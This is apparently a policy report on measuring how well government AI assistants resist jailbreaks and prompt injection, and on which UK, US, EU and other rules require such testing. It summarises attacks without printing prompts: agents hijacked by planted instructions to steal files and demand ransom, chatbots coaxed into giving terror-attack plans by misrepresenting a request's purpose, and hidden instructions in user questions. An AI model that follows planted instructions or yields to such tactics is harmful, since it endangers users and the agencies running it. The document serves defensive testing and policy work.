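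CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an agent might work: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent comes across instructions planted by an attacker while doing an ordinary job for a user. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting these attacks.

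The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to write attacks for this model. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had kept aside. This matters because an attack tuned to a few known tasks might fail on everything else. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

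The testers wrote the new attacks for the office setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three. An attacker who can practise on the model behind a service may therefore not need to know much about the service itself.

The model hadn't changed between the two measurements. It resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, so an agency that relied on the standard test would have seen an improvement and perhaps stopped testing. The percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced this one. They also come from agents that could send email and run programs, whereas an assistant such as GOV.UK Chat can only answer questions.

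### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker doesn't have to succeed on the first try. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 0.59% bound from the GDS pilots, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. Software can try far more often. A 2026 New York Times article describes AISI's testers sending one chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave them instructions for a biological weapon. Even at a 0.1% success rate, 5,000 independent tries would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

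CAISI measured how repeated attempts change an attack's success rate. It tested five tasks that an attacker might set an agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one try at each task and 80% after 25.

That is a large increase, but much less than the formula would predict. If every try had a 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average after 25 tries would be practically 100%. The increase was probably smaller because the tasks were not equally difficult. Suppose four tasks succeed 71% of the time on each try and a fifth never does. The average for a single try is 57%. After 25 tries, the four easy tasks have almost certainly succeeded and the hard one still hasn't, so the average is 80%. CAISI's tasks didn't split into two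 such distinct groups, but their success rates did differ widely.

Repeating an attack helps only when the same attack can produce different results, as it often can with language models. If the assistant recognises a trick every time, sending it again won't help.

An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success can rise with each try. But if GOV.UK Chat's staff noticed 30 failed jailbreaks from one account and suspended it, the attacker would need another account to reach a hundredth try. A test that allows unlimited attempts doesn't account for such responses.

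### Hours to the first success

A success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose to run. For instance, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a considerable improvement, but attackers can invent jailbreaks that the set doesn't include.

Testers can instead measure how long an expert needs to find an attack that works. The expert may use any method and can change it after every failure, so the result is closer to what a determined attacker would experience. The time also gives an agency some idea of which attackers to worry about. A prankster could spend ten minutes on an attack, but probably only a fraudster or a state would spend a week.

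AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers tried to get each model to help with biological weapons by finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes with the older model, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need much longer.

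AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so both models would have failed a pass-or-fail test. But the hours needed to jailbreak each one show that the newer model is much better protected.

In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, from helping with hacking. OpenAI reports that expert testers took six hours to develop an attack that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven in the earlier test, because the testers were seeking a different kind of forbidden help.

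The time needed to get past a model's safeguards can vary greatly between types of harmful request. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in a talk that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. The summary of Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the results to engineering effort, not to the models' intelligence. AISI explains that companies design some of their checks for one category of request, which leaves others less protected. A supplier's work against biological weapons may therefore do little to stop an assistant from giving personal tax advice or insulting a minister, so an agency would have to measure how long it takes to make the assistant break the agency's own rules.

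Expert hours are also a rough measure, because a tester may get lucky or already know a method that works. Copying an attack is much faster than inventing one, so an attack that took seven hours to develop can be repeated in minutes once somebody publishes it. Automation can also replace some of the experts' work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A useful report would therefore give the computing cost and the number of experts along with the hours.

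The earlier calculation also works for hours of testing if nobody succeeds. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% upper bound on that chance after T hours without a success is about 3/T. Five testers who each fail for 40 hours have worked 200 hours, which gives a bound of 1.5% per hour, or an average of at least 67 hours per success. But testers learn as they work, so the chance probably rises over time. Five people failing for a week each is therefore weaker evidence about what one person could do in five weeks than the bound implies.

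### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. They gave each chatbot one of two scenarios, mass casualties or damage to the electricity grid. All four resisted to some extent, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026). After consulting experts, GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable. Its report, published on 18 November 2026, does not disclose the prompts, the methods or which chatbot produced each plan.

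The companies behind the four chatbots also supply the models for many government assistants. GOV.UK Chat uses Claude, and America.gov uses Gemini and Grok. However, GAO tested general-purpose products, without the narrower range of topics, the search of official pages or the extra guardrails that an agency can add. The result is a good reason not to rely on the supplier's protections alone, but it does not measure how long it would take to get past a government assistant's safeguards.

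The test was also small, with one attack on each of four chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Even if the four attacks were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between the platforms, partly because the scenarios differed. The 12 hours is only an upper limit, so one chatbot could have lasted much longer than another.

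GAO did not test whether the chatbots gave an attacker an advantage over an ordinary web search. When Anthropic objected to this, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would have been useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators had also added material to the plans from other sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate this material from ChatGPT's, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Some of the chatbots' material was wrong, including parts of the maps, and GAO did not test every instruction.

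Anthropic could not verify GAO's results, but it accepted the central finding that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request (Associated Press, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, WFTV, 2026). Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI repeated the requests on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but GAO did not check these results. Repeating old requests on a new model is also a fixed test, like the one in which attacks on CAISI's agents succeeded only 11% of the time. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk and considers the paid American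 accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones.

One company responded to the suspicious conversations by suspending an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Monitoring that works only after 12 hours can help an operator discover an attack, but is too late to prevent one like this.

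### When the judge is wrong

All these rates depend on correctly judging which attempts succeeded. In a large test, another language model usually does the judging. It can count a harmless answer as a successful attack, which makes the assistant look less secure than it is, or miss a real success, which makes the assistant look more secure than it is.

Humans can correct the rate by rechecking a sample from both groups. Suppose a team runs 10,000 attacks and its automated judge counts 100 successes, a rate of 1%. People recheck all 100 and agree with 80. They then read a random 1,000 of the 9,900 answers that the judge had passed as safe, and find 10 successes that it missed. That is 1% of the sample, so there are probably about 99 in the whole group:

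corrected rate = (80 + 99) ÷ 10,000 = 1.79%

The judge had understated the rate of successful attacks by almost half, although it was right about 99% of the answers it passed. When successful attacks are rare and the judge passes thousands of answers, even a small error rate among those answers can mean it misses more attacks than it catches. If the team had rechecked only the 100 flagged answers, its estimate would have fallen to 0.8%, even further from the true rate.

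The corrected figure is still an estimate. Ten misses in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with about 48 to 181 misses in the whole group, so the true success rate could be between 1.3% and 2.6%. Even if people read 300 of the answers and found no misses, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, which allows for about 99 undetected successes.

A weak judge also makes a result of zero successes less convincing. The judge in this example found 80 of about 179 real successes, or 45%. If it reported none in 508 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.3% instead of 0.59%, because it would have missed more than half of any successes.

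The human reviewers should not see the judge's verdict first, since it might influence them. AISI said in its 2025 report that checking the quality of its automated graders was a significant focus, and it published a statistical framework for assessing them that year. In 2026 it added a tool that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Such a tool can save money, but if the judge keeps making the same mistake, collecting more answers only makes the wrong rate look more precise.

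### Rare failures and serious ones

A low average failure rate can hide the failures that matter most. In GAO's test of ChatGPT, investigators needed only a few bad answers, and they obtained usable information for an attack. OpenAI reviewed 325 of the chatbot's responses, and FedScoop reports that the company found three that fell short of its policies. If both figures describe the same review, the failure rate by OpenAI's count was 0.9%, which might look acceptable in a summary.

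The same thing can happen with a tax assistant. Suppose testers make 9,900 attempts to get football predictions and other off-topic answers, and 100 attempts to get another taxpayer's records. Every football attempt fails, as do the other off-topic ones, but five attempts on the records succeed. The overall success rate is 0.05%, while the rate for the records is 5%. An official who saw only the overall rate might approve an assistant that reveals private data in one of every 20 attempts to get it.

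CAISI makes a similar point about its five tasks, whose 57% average success rate doesn't show how often each attack worked or how much harm it could do. Hijacking an agent to send a harmless email does little damage, so a high success rate for that task is not very alarming. Getting the agent to steal the user's files and demand a ransom worked much less often, but CAISI considers it worth preventing because the harm would be so great. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous.

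Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each class of harm, along with the number of attempts. For example, Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by severity, and in September 2026 it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The strength of that reassurance depends on how hard the testers looked for that kind of jailbreak. If all 10,000 attempts on the tax assistant had failed, the upper bound would be 0.03% for the whole test, but still 3% for the taxpayers' records, with only 100 attempts.

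An agency can get more useful results from the same budget by making fewer attempts to cause harmless mischief and more attempts to cause serious failures. However, each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so if the agency reports six classes and their results are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agency can divide the 5% by six and use the stricter figure for each class, which changes the shortcut from 3/n to about 4.8/n. A bound of 0.1% would then take 4,786 attempts in each class instead of 2,995, or about 28,700 in total, and every attempt would have to fail.

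## Which laws and policies require testing before release?

None of the laws and policies described below expressly requires agencies to test whether an assistant that only gives information can be jailbroken. They do require agencies to test other things, such as computer security, the protection of personal data, and AI that helps make decisions about people.

These rules are not equally binding. A regulator or a court can enforce a law. Departments must follow government policy, much as staff must follow an employer's instructions, but a member of the public usually can't enforce it. Guidance is not binding unless an agency writes it into a contract with a supplier.

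### United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, so the legal duties come mainly from data protection. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to GOV.UK Chat because the system stores questions for 12 months and some contain personal details. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk and, where appropriate, a process for testing it regularly. This duty applies whether or not a system makes decisions.

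However, Article 32 protects personal data, not the government's reputation. It would cover a flaw that let a stranger read stored conversations, but not a jailbreak that made the assistant insult a minister. The data protection regulator can fine a public body or order it to change its practices. In 2023 it fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for exposing the email addresses of Afghans who hoped to move to Britain.

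The same law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. A DPIA is a written analysis of what could go wrong for those people and how the body plans to protect them. The law's examples of high risk include automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects. GOV.UK Chat doesn't do this, but the use of new technology can also help make a DPIA necessary. If a high risk would remain despite the protections, the body must consult the regulator before it starts. The DPIA is therefore the closest thing in British law to a check that a system must pass before release, although officials can complete one without testing the system by attacking it.

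The Government Digital Service completed its DPIA and a Secure by Design assessment for GOV.UK Chat in September 2025. Secure by Design is a government policy that requires central departments to build security into a digital service from the start and keep checking it.

The IT Health Check also took place that month. A company approved by the National Cyber Security Centre normally carries out this check, which concentrates on networks, servers and software, so a department could pass without anyone attempting a jailbreak. GDS went beyond these policies by adding jailbreaks to its own check and bringing in AISI.

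The Government Digital Service (GDS) published its record of GOV.UK Chat because of a different policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central departments have had to follow since 2024. The standard covers tools that strongly influence decisions about the public and tools that deal directly with the public, so a public-facing chatbot needs a record even if it makes no decisions. In the space for appeals, GDS wrote that "no decisions are made or assisted by the tool".

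Departments can describe tests and risks on the form, but it sets no minimum test result. GDS used it to report red teaming with "adversarial and edge-case inputs". In principle, a department that had done no red teaming could leave out any mention of it and still publish a valid record.

Two pieces of UK guidance come closer to the testing a government assistant needs. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises departments to test an AI product fully before deploying it. Under the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whoever operates an AI system should test its security before deployment, preferably using independent testers with relevant skills. ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the code into a technical standard, TS 104 223.

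The code applies to AI systems because they can be attacked, regardless of what decisions they make, so it fits GOV.UK Chat well. But it is voluntary, so agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. It may be most useful in contracts, where an agency can require a supplier to meet the ETSI standard.

### United States: testing for "high-impact" AI

American policy used to mention red teaming by name. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined it as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. The order required companies building the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, and asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies, for recommendations on red-teaming generative AI. OMB's memorandum of March 2024, M-24-10, then encouraged agencies to request such results from their suppliers.

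President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), and OMB replaced its memorandum that April with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The new memorandum binds federal agencies, including independent regulators, but does not cover national security systems. Its main text requires "pre-deployment testing" but does not use the words "red teaming".

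The new policy kept much of the earlier approach. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, calling it "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place".

The duty to test covers only "high-impact" AI. The Executive Office of the President defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, privacy, safety or access to government services. Software whose output leads an agency to reject a benefit claim would qualify, but an assistant that explains how to make a claim probably would not.

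The definition does not specify whose decision counts, but OMB probably did not mean to include decisions by members of the public. The memorandum's introduction refers to decisions that the federal government makes, and its list of uses presumed to be high-impact refers to "an agency decision or action". If the public's decisions did count, many information-only assistants would be high-impact. For example, a landlord who relies on an assistant's answer to fill in a tax return has made a decision with legal effects, and the answer was its principal basis.

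That list includes the ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits, judging those applications, and detecting fraud against government services. It also includes translation, but only where the translated response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. An assistant that explained filing deadlines in Spanish would be outside the category, even if thousands of people relied on it.

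An official who decides that a use on the list is not high-impact must give the agency's chief AI officer the reasons in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. A use that isn't on the list needs no such explanation, so the public may never learn if anyone considered whether a particular chatbot is high-impact.

### What high-impact status involves

The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. An agency without access to the underlying model must test it another way, such as by sending questions to the service and examining the answers. An agency therefore cannot skip testing just because its supplier keeps the model secret.

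The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after defences and testing. After release, the agency must monitor the system for performance and security problems.

The memorandum does not clearly require agencies to test an assistant by attacking it. It lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the things that can create risk, but its example is an outsider who tricks AI into misclassifying an input, and the paragraph on testing doesn't mention attackers. An agency could test a high-impact assistant using only ordinary questions and argue that it had complied. The independent reviewer might object, but the memorandum does not require the reviewer to know anything about security.

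Since 3 April 2026, agencies have had to document their compliance and safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but only after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver each year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver.

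Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Participation must be optional where possible. GOV.UK Chat's four-week test, capped at 2,000 volunteers, would probably have qualified under the American rule, but America.gov would not, because it opened to the entire country with no end date.

The agency mostly checks itself. OMB can ask for the documents, but the memorandum does not provide for outside testers or fines.

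### Other American rules that reach an assistant

A second OMB memorandum from April 2025, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI and carries the high-impact requirements into contracts. M-25-21 also encourages agencies, but does not require them, to find out "where practicable" whether a supplier has trained its system on known test data, which would inflate its test results. This is good advice for anyone buying protection against jailbreaks, since CAISI's agents resisted familiar attacks far better than new ones.

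In December 2025 OMB issued a memorandum, M-26-04, on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. It covers every language model that agencies buy, whether or not its use is high-impact, but OMB still requires testing before deployment only for systems that affect decisions.

An older law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), covers the security of the computers that support an assistant. It requires agencies to test the security of their information systems at least once a year, and a senior official must authorise a system before it operates. FISMA would cover America.gov even if it never helped to decide anything.

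Cloud services that hold federal data also go through FedRAMP, a government programme that assesses their security once so that many agencies can use the result. Independent assessors carry out penetration tests. For moderate and high-risk systems, the programme's Revision 5 requirements include red-team exercises in the older sense of the term, in which a team imitates intruders trying to get into an organisation's computers. The team could complete such an exercise without prompting the language model.

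M-25-21 makes a similar distinction. It applies to a system's AI functions and not to the entire information system, so it would not cover the login service that America.gov is due to adopt. Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* reports that in September 2026 the login service added code that can place an identifier in a visitor's browser before the visitor signs in. The identifier lasts for 20 years, and a later change attached it to the service's analytics. A red team that tested only the chatbot would not find this code.

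The American document that best fits a public chatbot is a voluntary profile of generative AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops technical standards, published it in July 2024. The profile distinguishes between red teaming by members of the public, experts, a mix of the two, and people assisted by AI. An agency could use it to plan a test, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to do so.

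Government testing of the models themselves is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to let the government test advanced models for 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials wanted to make this compulsory, but the final order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The framework covers companies such as Google and OpenAI, not the agencies that build assistants on their models. The same order required the federal cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives within 30 days on defending civilian government systems, according to *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026). Such directives can oblige an agency to fix its servers, but they are unlikely to set rules for what a chatbot may write.

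### Did the America.gov order require a test?

President Trump signed the America.gov order on 29 September 2026, after the site had opened that morning, so nothing in the order could have been a condition of the first release.

The press accounts mention two general security requirements for later releases. Biometric Update reports that agencies must connect their services in a "secure and privacy-preserving manner", and FedScoop reports that they must follow federal cybersecurity requirements when connecting to the login service. No account describes a test that the assistant must pass or uses the term "red teaming". The order leaves each agency in control of its own records about individuals, except where the Privacy Act or another law allows access. This limits the records that a compromised assistant would be authorized to access.

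OMB could still add a testing requirement. MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform* reports that OMB has 90 days to issue guidance to agencies, so the guidance is due by 28 December 2026. Passport applications are also due to start on the site in December, so the first real transactions might begin before agencies have the guidance.

Passports also raise the question of which uses count as "high-impact". Mary Bati, an official at the National Design Studio, which built the site, told an interviewer that the chatbot will not be "adjudicating passports". She called it a doorway to the State Department's own system, FedScoop reports. Her description suggests that the chatbot is not high-impact, but OMB's list of high-impact uses includes the ability to apply for a critical federal service, separately from the judging of applications.

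Whether an assistant counts as high-impact may depend on what it does when people first try to apply. If it only links to a form, its output is hardly the basis of a decision. An official would have more trouble explaining why an assistant isn't high-impact if it tells people that they can't apply or chooses which form they complete.

America.gov ended its reply about a third term for Trump with "I am not giving legal advice", according to Business Today's *Trump’s America.gov goes live*. The disclaimer may discourage people from relying on the answer, but it would not settle whether the assistant is high-impact, because OMB's definition depends on how the output is used.

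The order exempts the Internal Revenue Service from moving tax filing to America.gov, but M-25-21 still applies to any AI the agency uses, including a tax assistant.

### European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law in this comparison, and it sorts AI systems by purpose. Romania's ANA, which gives taxpayers general information, most likely falls under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but it does not require security testing.

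The strict duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In public services, this category includes AI that authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that assessed whether a particular parent qualified for child benefit would probably fall into this category, but one that only explained the rules would not.

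It is less clear whether this category covers tax systems. Working out how much tax someone owes differs from deciding whether they can have a benefit, so a system could affect a person's tax bill without falling into this category. A system that decides who gets a tax credit might be covered if the credit works like a benefit. The Act also has a high-risk category for law enforcement, but according to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), AI for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as law enforcement. The recital does not exempt tax authorities from the other categories.

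For high-risk systems, the Act comes closer than M-25-21 to requiring test attacks. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes into service, against measures and thresholds the provider set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. A provider would find it hard to show this resistance without attacking the system, although the article does not specify how many attacks are enough or who should carry them out.

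For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system and does not need outside approval first. National authorities can investigate afterwards and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European benefits agency that releases an assistant before December 2027 will therefore not yet have to meet Articles 9 and 15, even if the assistant evaluates claims.

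The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing in one place, Article 55, which applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. An annex gives red teaming as an example of such testing. An agency that builds on one of these models benefits indirectly, but the model's maker has no reason to check whether a particular tax assistant gives personal advice and would not know what the agency had put in its system prompt.

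Two other European laws apply regardless of what an assistant decides. The EU GDPR contains the same Article 32 duty to test the security of personal data where appropriate. The NIS2 Directive requires central government bodies, among others, to manage their cybersecurity risks and have procedures for judging whether their security measures work. Like the British and American laws, both protect data and systems, so a rude or false answer might not breach either law.

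### Singapore, Australia and India

Singapore's published AI tests are voluntary. They include IMDA's starter kit, the most detailed guide to attacking a chatbot among the documents compared here. Singapore's agencies must follow IM8, a government technology manual that covers the security of their systems in general.

Version 2 of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, in force since December 2025, requires most central government bodies to complete an impact assessment for certain uses of AI. A use can need an assessment because it influences administrative decisions or because it interacts directly with the public without human review. The second description fits an information-only tax assistant well. This written assessment doesn't test the system by attacking it, but it at least makes officials consider what could go wrong.

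In India, a government web application normally needs a security audit by a firm approved by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, before it goes live. Kar Saathi is on a government tax portal, so this practice is relevant to it even if it only answers general questions. Auditors look mainly for software flaws, much as in a British IT Health Check.

### The rules compared

The third column concerns an assistant that explains tax rules to the public but can't open or change anyone's tax records.

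| Rule | Force | Covers the assistant? | Testing | Who checks, and what happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Law | Yes, if it handles personal data | Regular security tests where appropriate; DPIA if the risk is high | Regulator can order changes or fine |
| UK Secure by Design and IT Health Check | Government policy and practice | Yes | Security assessment and penetration test | Department and approved testers; department must deal with the faults |
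| UK transparency standard | Government policy | Yes | None required; department describes its own | Readers of the published record; no pass mark |
| UK AI Playbook, cyber security code and ETSI standard | Guidance | Yes | Full testing; independent security testing | No compulsory check |
| US M-25-21 | Binding on agencies | Probably not | "Pre-deployment testing" | Agency's own reviewer, with reports to OMB; agency must stop using the AI |
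| US FISMA and FedRAMP | Law | Yes, as a computer system | Security tests, including red-team exercises for some cloud services | Officials and independent assessors; authorisation can be refused |
| US NIST profile | Voluntary | Yes | Red teaming by name | No compulsory check |
| US America.gov order | Binding on agencies | Only if connected to America.gov | None reported | OMB guidance due by 28 December 2026 |
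| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Law | Yes | None; users must know it is AI | National authorities; possible fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 for benefit decisions | No | Tests before use against set thresholds; resistance to attack | Provider assesses itself; authorities can order withdrawal |
| Singapore starter kit | Voluntary | Yes | Tests with hostile prompts | No compulsory check |
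| Australian AI policy | Binding on most central bodies | Probably | Impact assessment | Responsible officials in the agency |
| Indian security audit | Government requirement | Yes, as a web application | Security audit | Approved auditor; release can be delayed |

### Should the duty to test follow decisions or exposure?

The table partly supports the idea that an assistant can avoid the strictest duties because it only informs people. M-25-21 and the EU's high-risk duties have the most demanding requirements for testing AI itself, but whether they apply depends on the AI's role in decisions. The British transparency standard, the Australian policy, and the laws on personal data and computer security cover assistants that only give information, but they mostly require paperwork or tests of the systems around the model.

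There are good reasons to concentrate on decisions. A benefit office that wrongly rejects a claim leaves the claimant without money until somebody corrects the mistake, while a person who gets a wrong answer about the benefit can still follow the link, phone the office or apply anyway. Testing also takes a lot of staff time, which Ofcom estimates at 143 person-days for a single harm. A duty to red-team every public chatbot would include one that gives the opening hours of parks, and would take skilled people away from testing systems that can stop someone's income.

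A strict duty to test could also do harm by delaying useful assistants. People who couldn't ask a government assistant about tax would ask a commercial one, and GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government better than widely used consumer assistants. Officials also know in advance whether their system will make decisions, but can only guess how many people will attack it. GOV.UK Chat and America.gov both launched nationwide, but people reacted to them very differently in the first few days.

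However, attackers don't choose systems by their legal effect. M-25-21 presumes that a program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud is high-impact if an agency bases decisions on the scores. If only trained staff can use the program, a stranger can't type anything into it, although a fraudster could still shape a claim to get a low score. America.gov accepts questions from anyone but, on the available evidence, is probably outside the high-impact category. Its first-day answers on political subjects made news around the world, even though they weren't used to make decisions about anyone.

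People who rely on a wrong answer may also have less protection than people who receive a wrong decision. The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Someone who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer has no such decision to appeal. Following the link would not always have prevented the mistake, since an attacker may have changed the page.

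M-25-21 does not clearly require agencies to test even high-impact systems by attacking them, so moving information-only assistants into that category would not solve the problem. The agency would have more documents to write and might still test only with ordinary questions. The EU's Article 15 is more useful because it covers resistance to attacks by outsiders, but applying it to every chatbot along with all the other high-risk duties would be a heavy burden.

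A narrower duty would fit the risk better. Governments could require a short red-team exercise for any assistant open to a large number of people, with a separate, tougher requirement for assistants that can access personal records. The America.gov order already uses a threshold of 100,000 users in 12 months to decide which services must join the site, so agencies have a reason to count users. A similar threshold for testing would miss small assistants that attract determined attackers, and officials would have to forecast how many people would use a new service. It would still cover America.gov before launch, which the decision-based rule probably did not.

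## How does an agency set the requirement for one assistant?

A general duty to test leaves most practical questions open. An official who reads "pre-deployment testing" in the American memorandum still doesn't know how many attacks to run, who should run them or how many may succeed. The agency has to settle this for its own assistant in a written requirement, and finish it before the tests begin. That takes seven decisions:

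1. List the harms that an attack could cause.
2. Rate each harm by its severity and by what the attacker would gain.
3. Fix what the testers may see and use, such as the system prompt or test accounts.
4. Set the number of attempts or expert hours for each harm.
5. Set a pass mark for each harm.
6. Name the official who may accept the residual risk.
7. State which results block release.

An agency that starts with the fourth decision will probably spend its attempts on whatever is easiest to test.

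### A risk register for tax authorities

A tax authority can take its first list of harms from the register of 20 risks in *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, a 2026 article in the American accountants' magazine The Tax Adviser. Danny Werfel, who headed the US Internal Revenue Service from March 2023 to January 2025, based the register on earlier literature, existing risk frameworks, conversations with tax officials and his own experience. It is informed opinion, and he did not test it on working chatbots.

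*AI Risk Register for Tax Authorities*, Werfel's appendix to the article, gives each risk a description, an imagined case and some controls. It sorts the risks into four groups: wrong information, unfair treatment, security and data, and the authority's own capacity to manage AI.

In Werfel's example of prompt injection, a taxpayer asks a question containing hidden instructions, which make the chatbot go beyond its permitted topics and reveal how the tax authority detects suspicious returns. The controls include filtering, red teaming before release, and monitoring afterwards. Werfel's definition covers most jailbreaks, but an agency that copied his example could test only users' questions and forget to test for instructions planted in the chatbot's source pages.

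In Werfel's case of data leakage, a supplier keeps anonymised conversations to train its models, and a researcher identifies taxpayers by combining the conversations with public records. Jailbreak attempts would not find this fault because nobody attacks the chatbot, so Werfel's first control is a contract term that forbids the supplier from keeping or reusing the data.

In Werfel's example of how the register leads to a decision, a state tax department wants a chatbot to answer 8,000 to 10,000 questions a week from anonymous users on simple matters such as filing deadlines and office addresses. Werfel sorts the relevant risks into three tiers, and the department cannot launch the chatbot until it has every first-tier risk under control. His conditions for launch include a rate of at most 1% for confident false answers in independent testing, proof that the chatbot declines questions outside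 its scope, a disclaimer approved by the department's lawyer, and a deputy commissioner's signature.

Prompt injection is not among these conditions. Werfel marks it as of "limited" relevance to this chatbot and so gives it no score or tier. He does not explain why, but the chatbot can't open accounts or carry out transactions, so an attacker would gain little. Yet elsewhere in the same case, he has the commissioner consider a pause if anyone publicly reports an out-of-scope answer. A prankster could use prompt injection to get such an answer and post a screenshot. The department might also test the chatbot's scope only with plainly worded questions, and so not learn how it handles disguised ones.

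The register recommends red teaming but doesn't specify how many attacks to run, who should run them, what access the testers should have or what counts as a pass. The 1% limit on false answers also needs a set number of test questions. The department would need to check about 300 answers and find none false to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%.

### Rating harms by what an attacker gains

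Werfel rates each risk on a grid that combines its likelihood with its impact. Before a service opens, the likelihood of deliberate attacks is hard to judge because there are no attempts to count. The attacker's likely gain is a better guide, since people put more effort into attacks that would gain them more. The table applies Werfel's grid to the fictional tax assistant, with gain in place of likelihood.

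| Harm | Severity | Attacker's gain | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A football prediction | Low | Low | Low |
| An insult to a minister | Medium | Medium, from a screenshot that spreads | Medium |
| A false tax deadline shown to other users | High | Medium | High |
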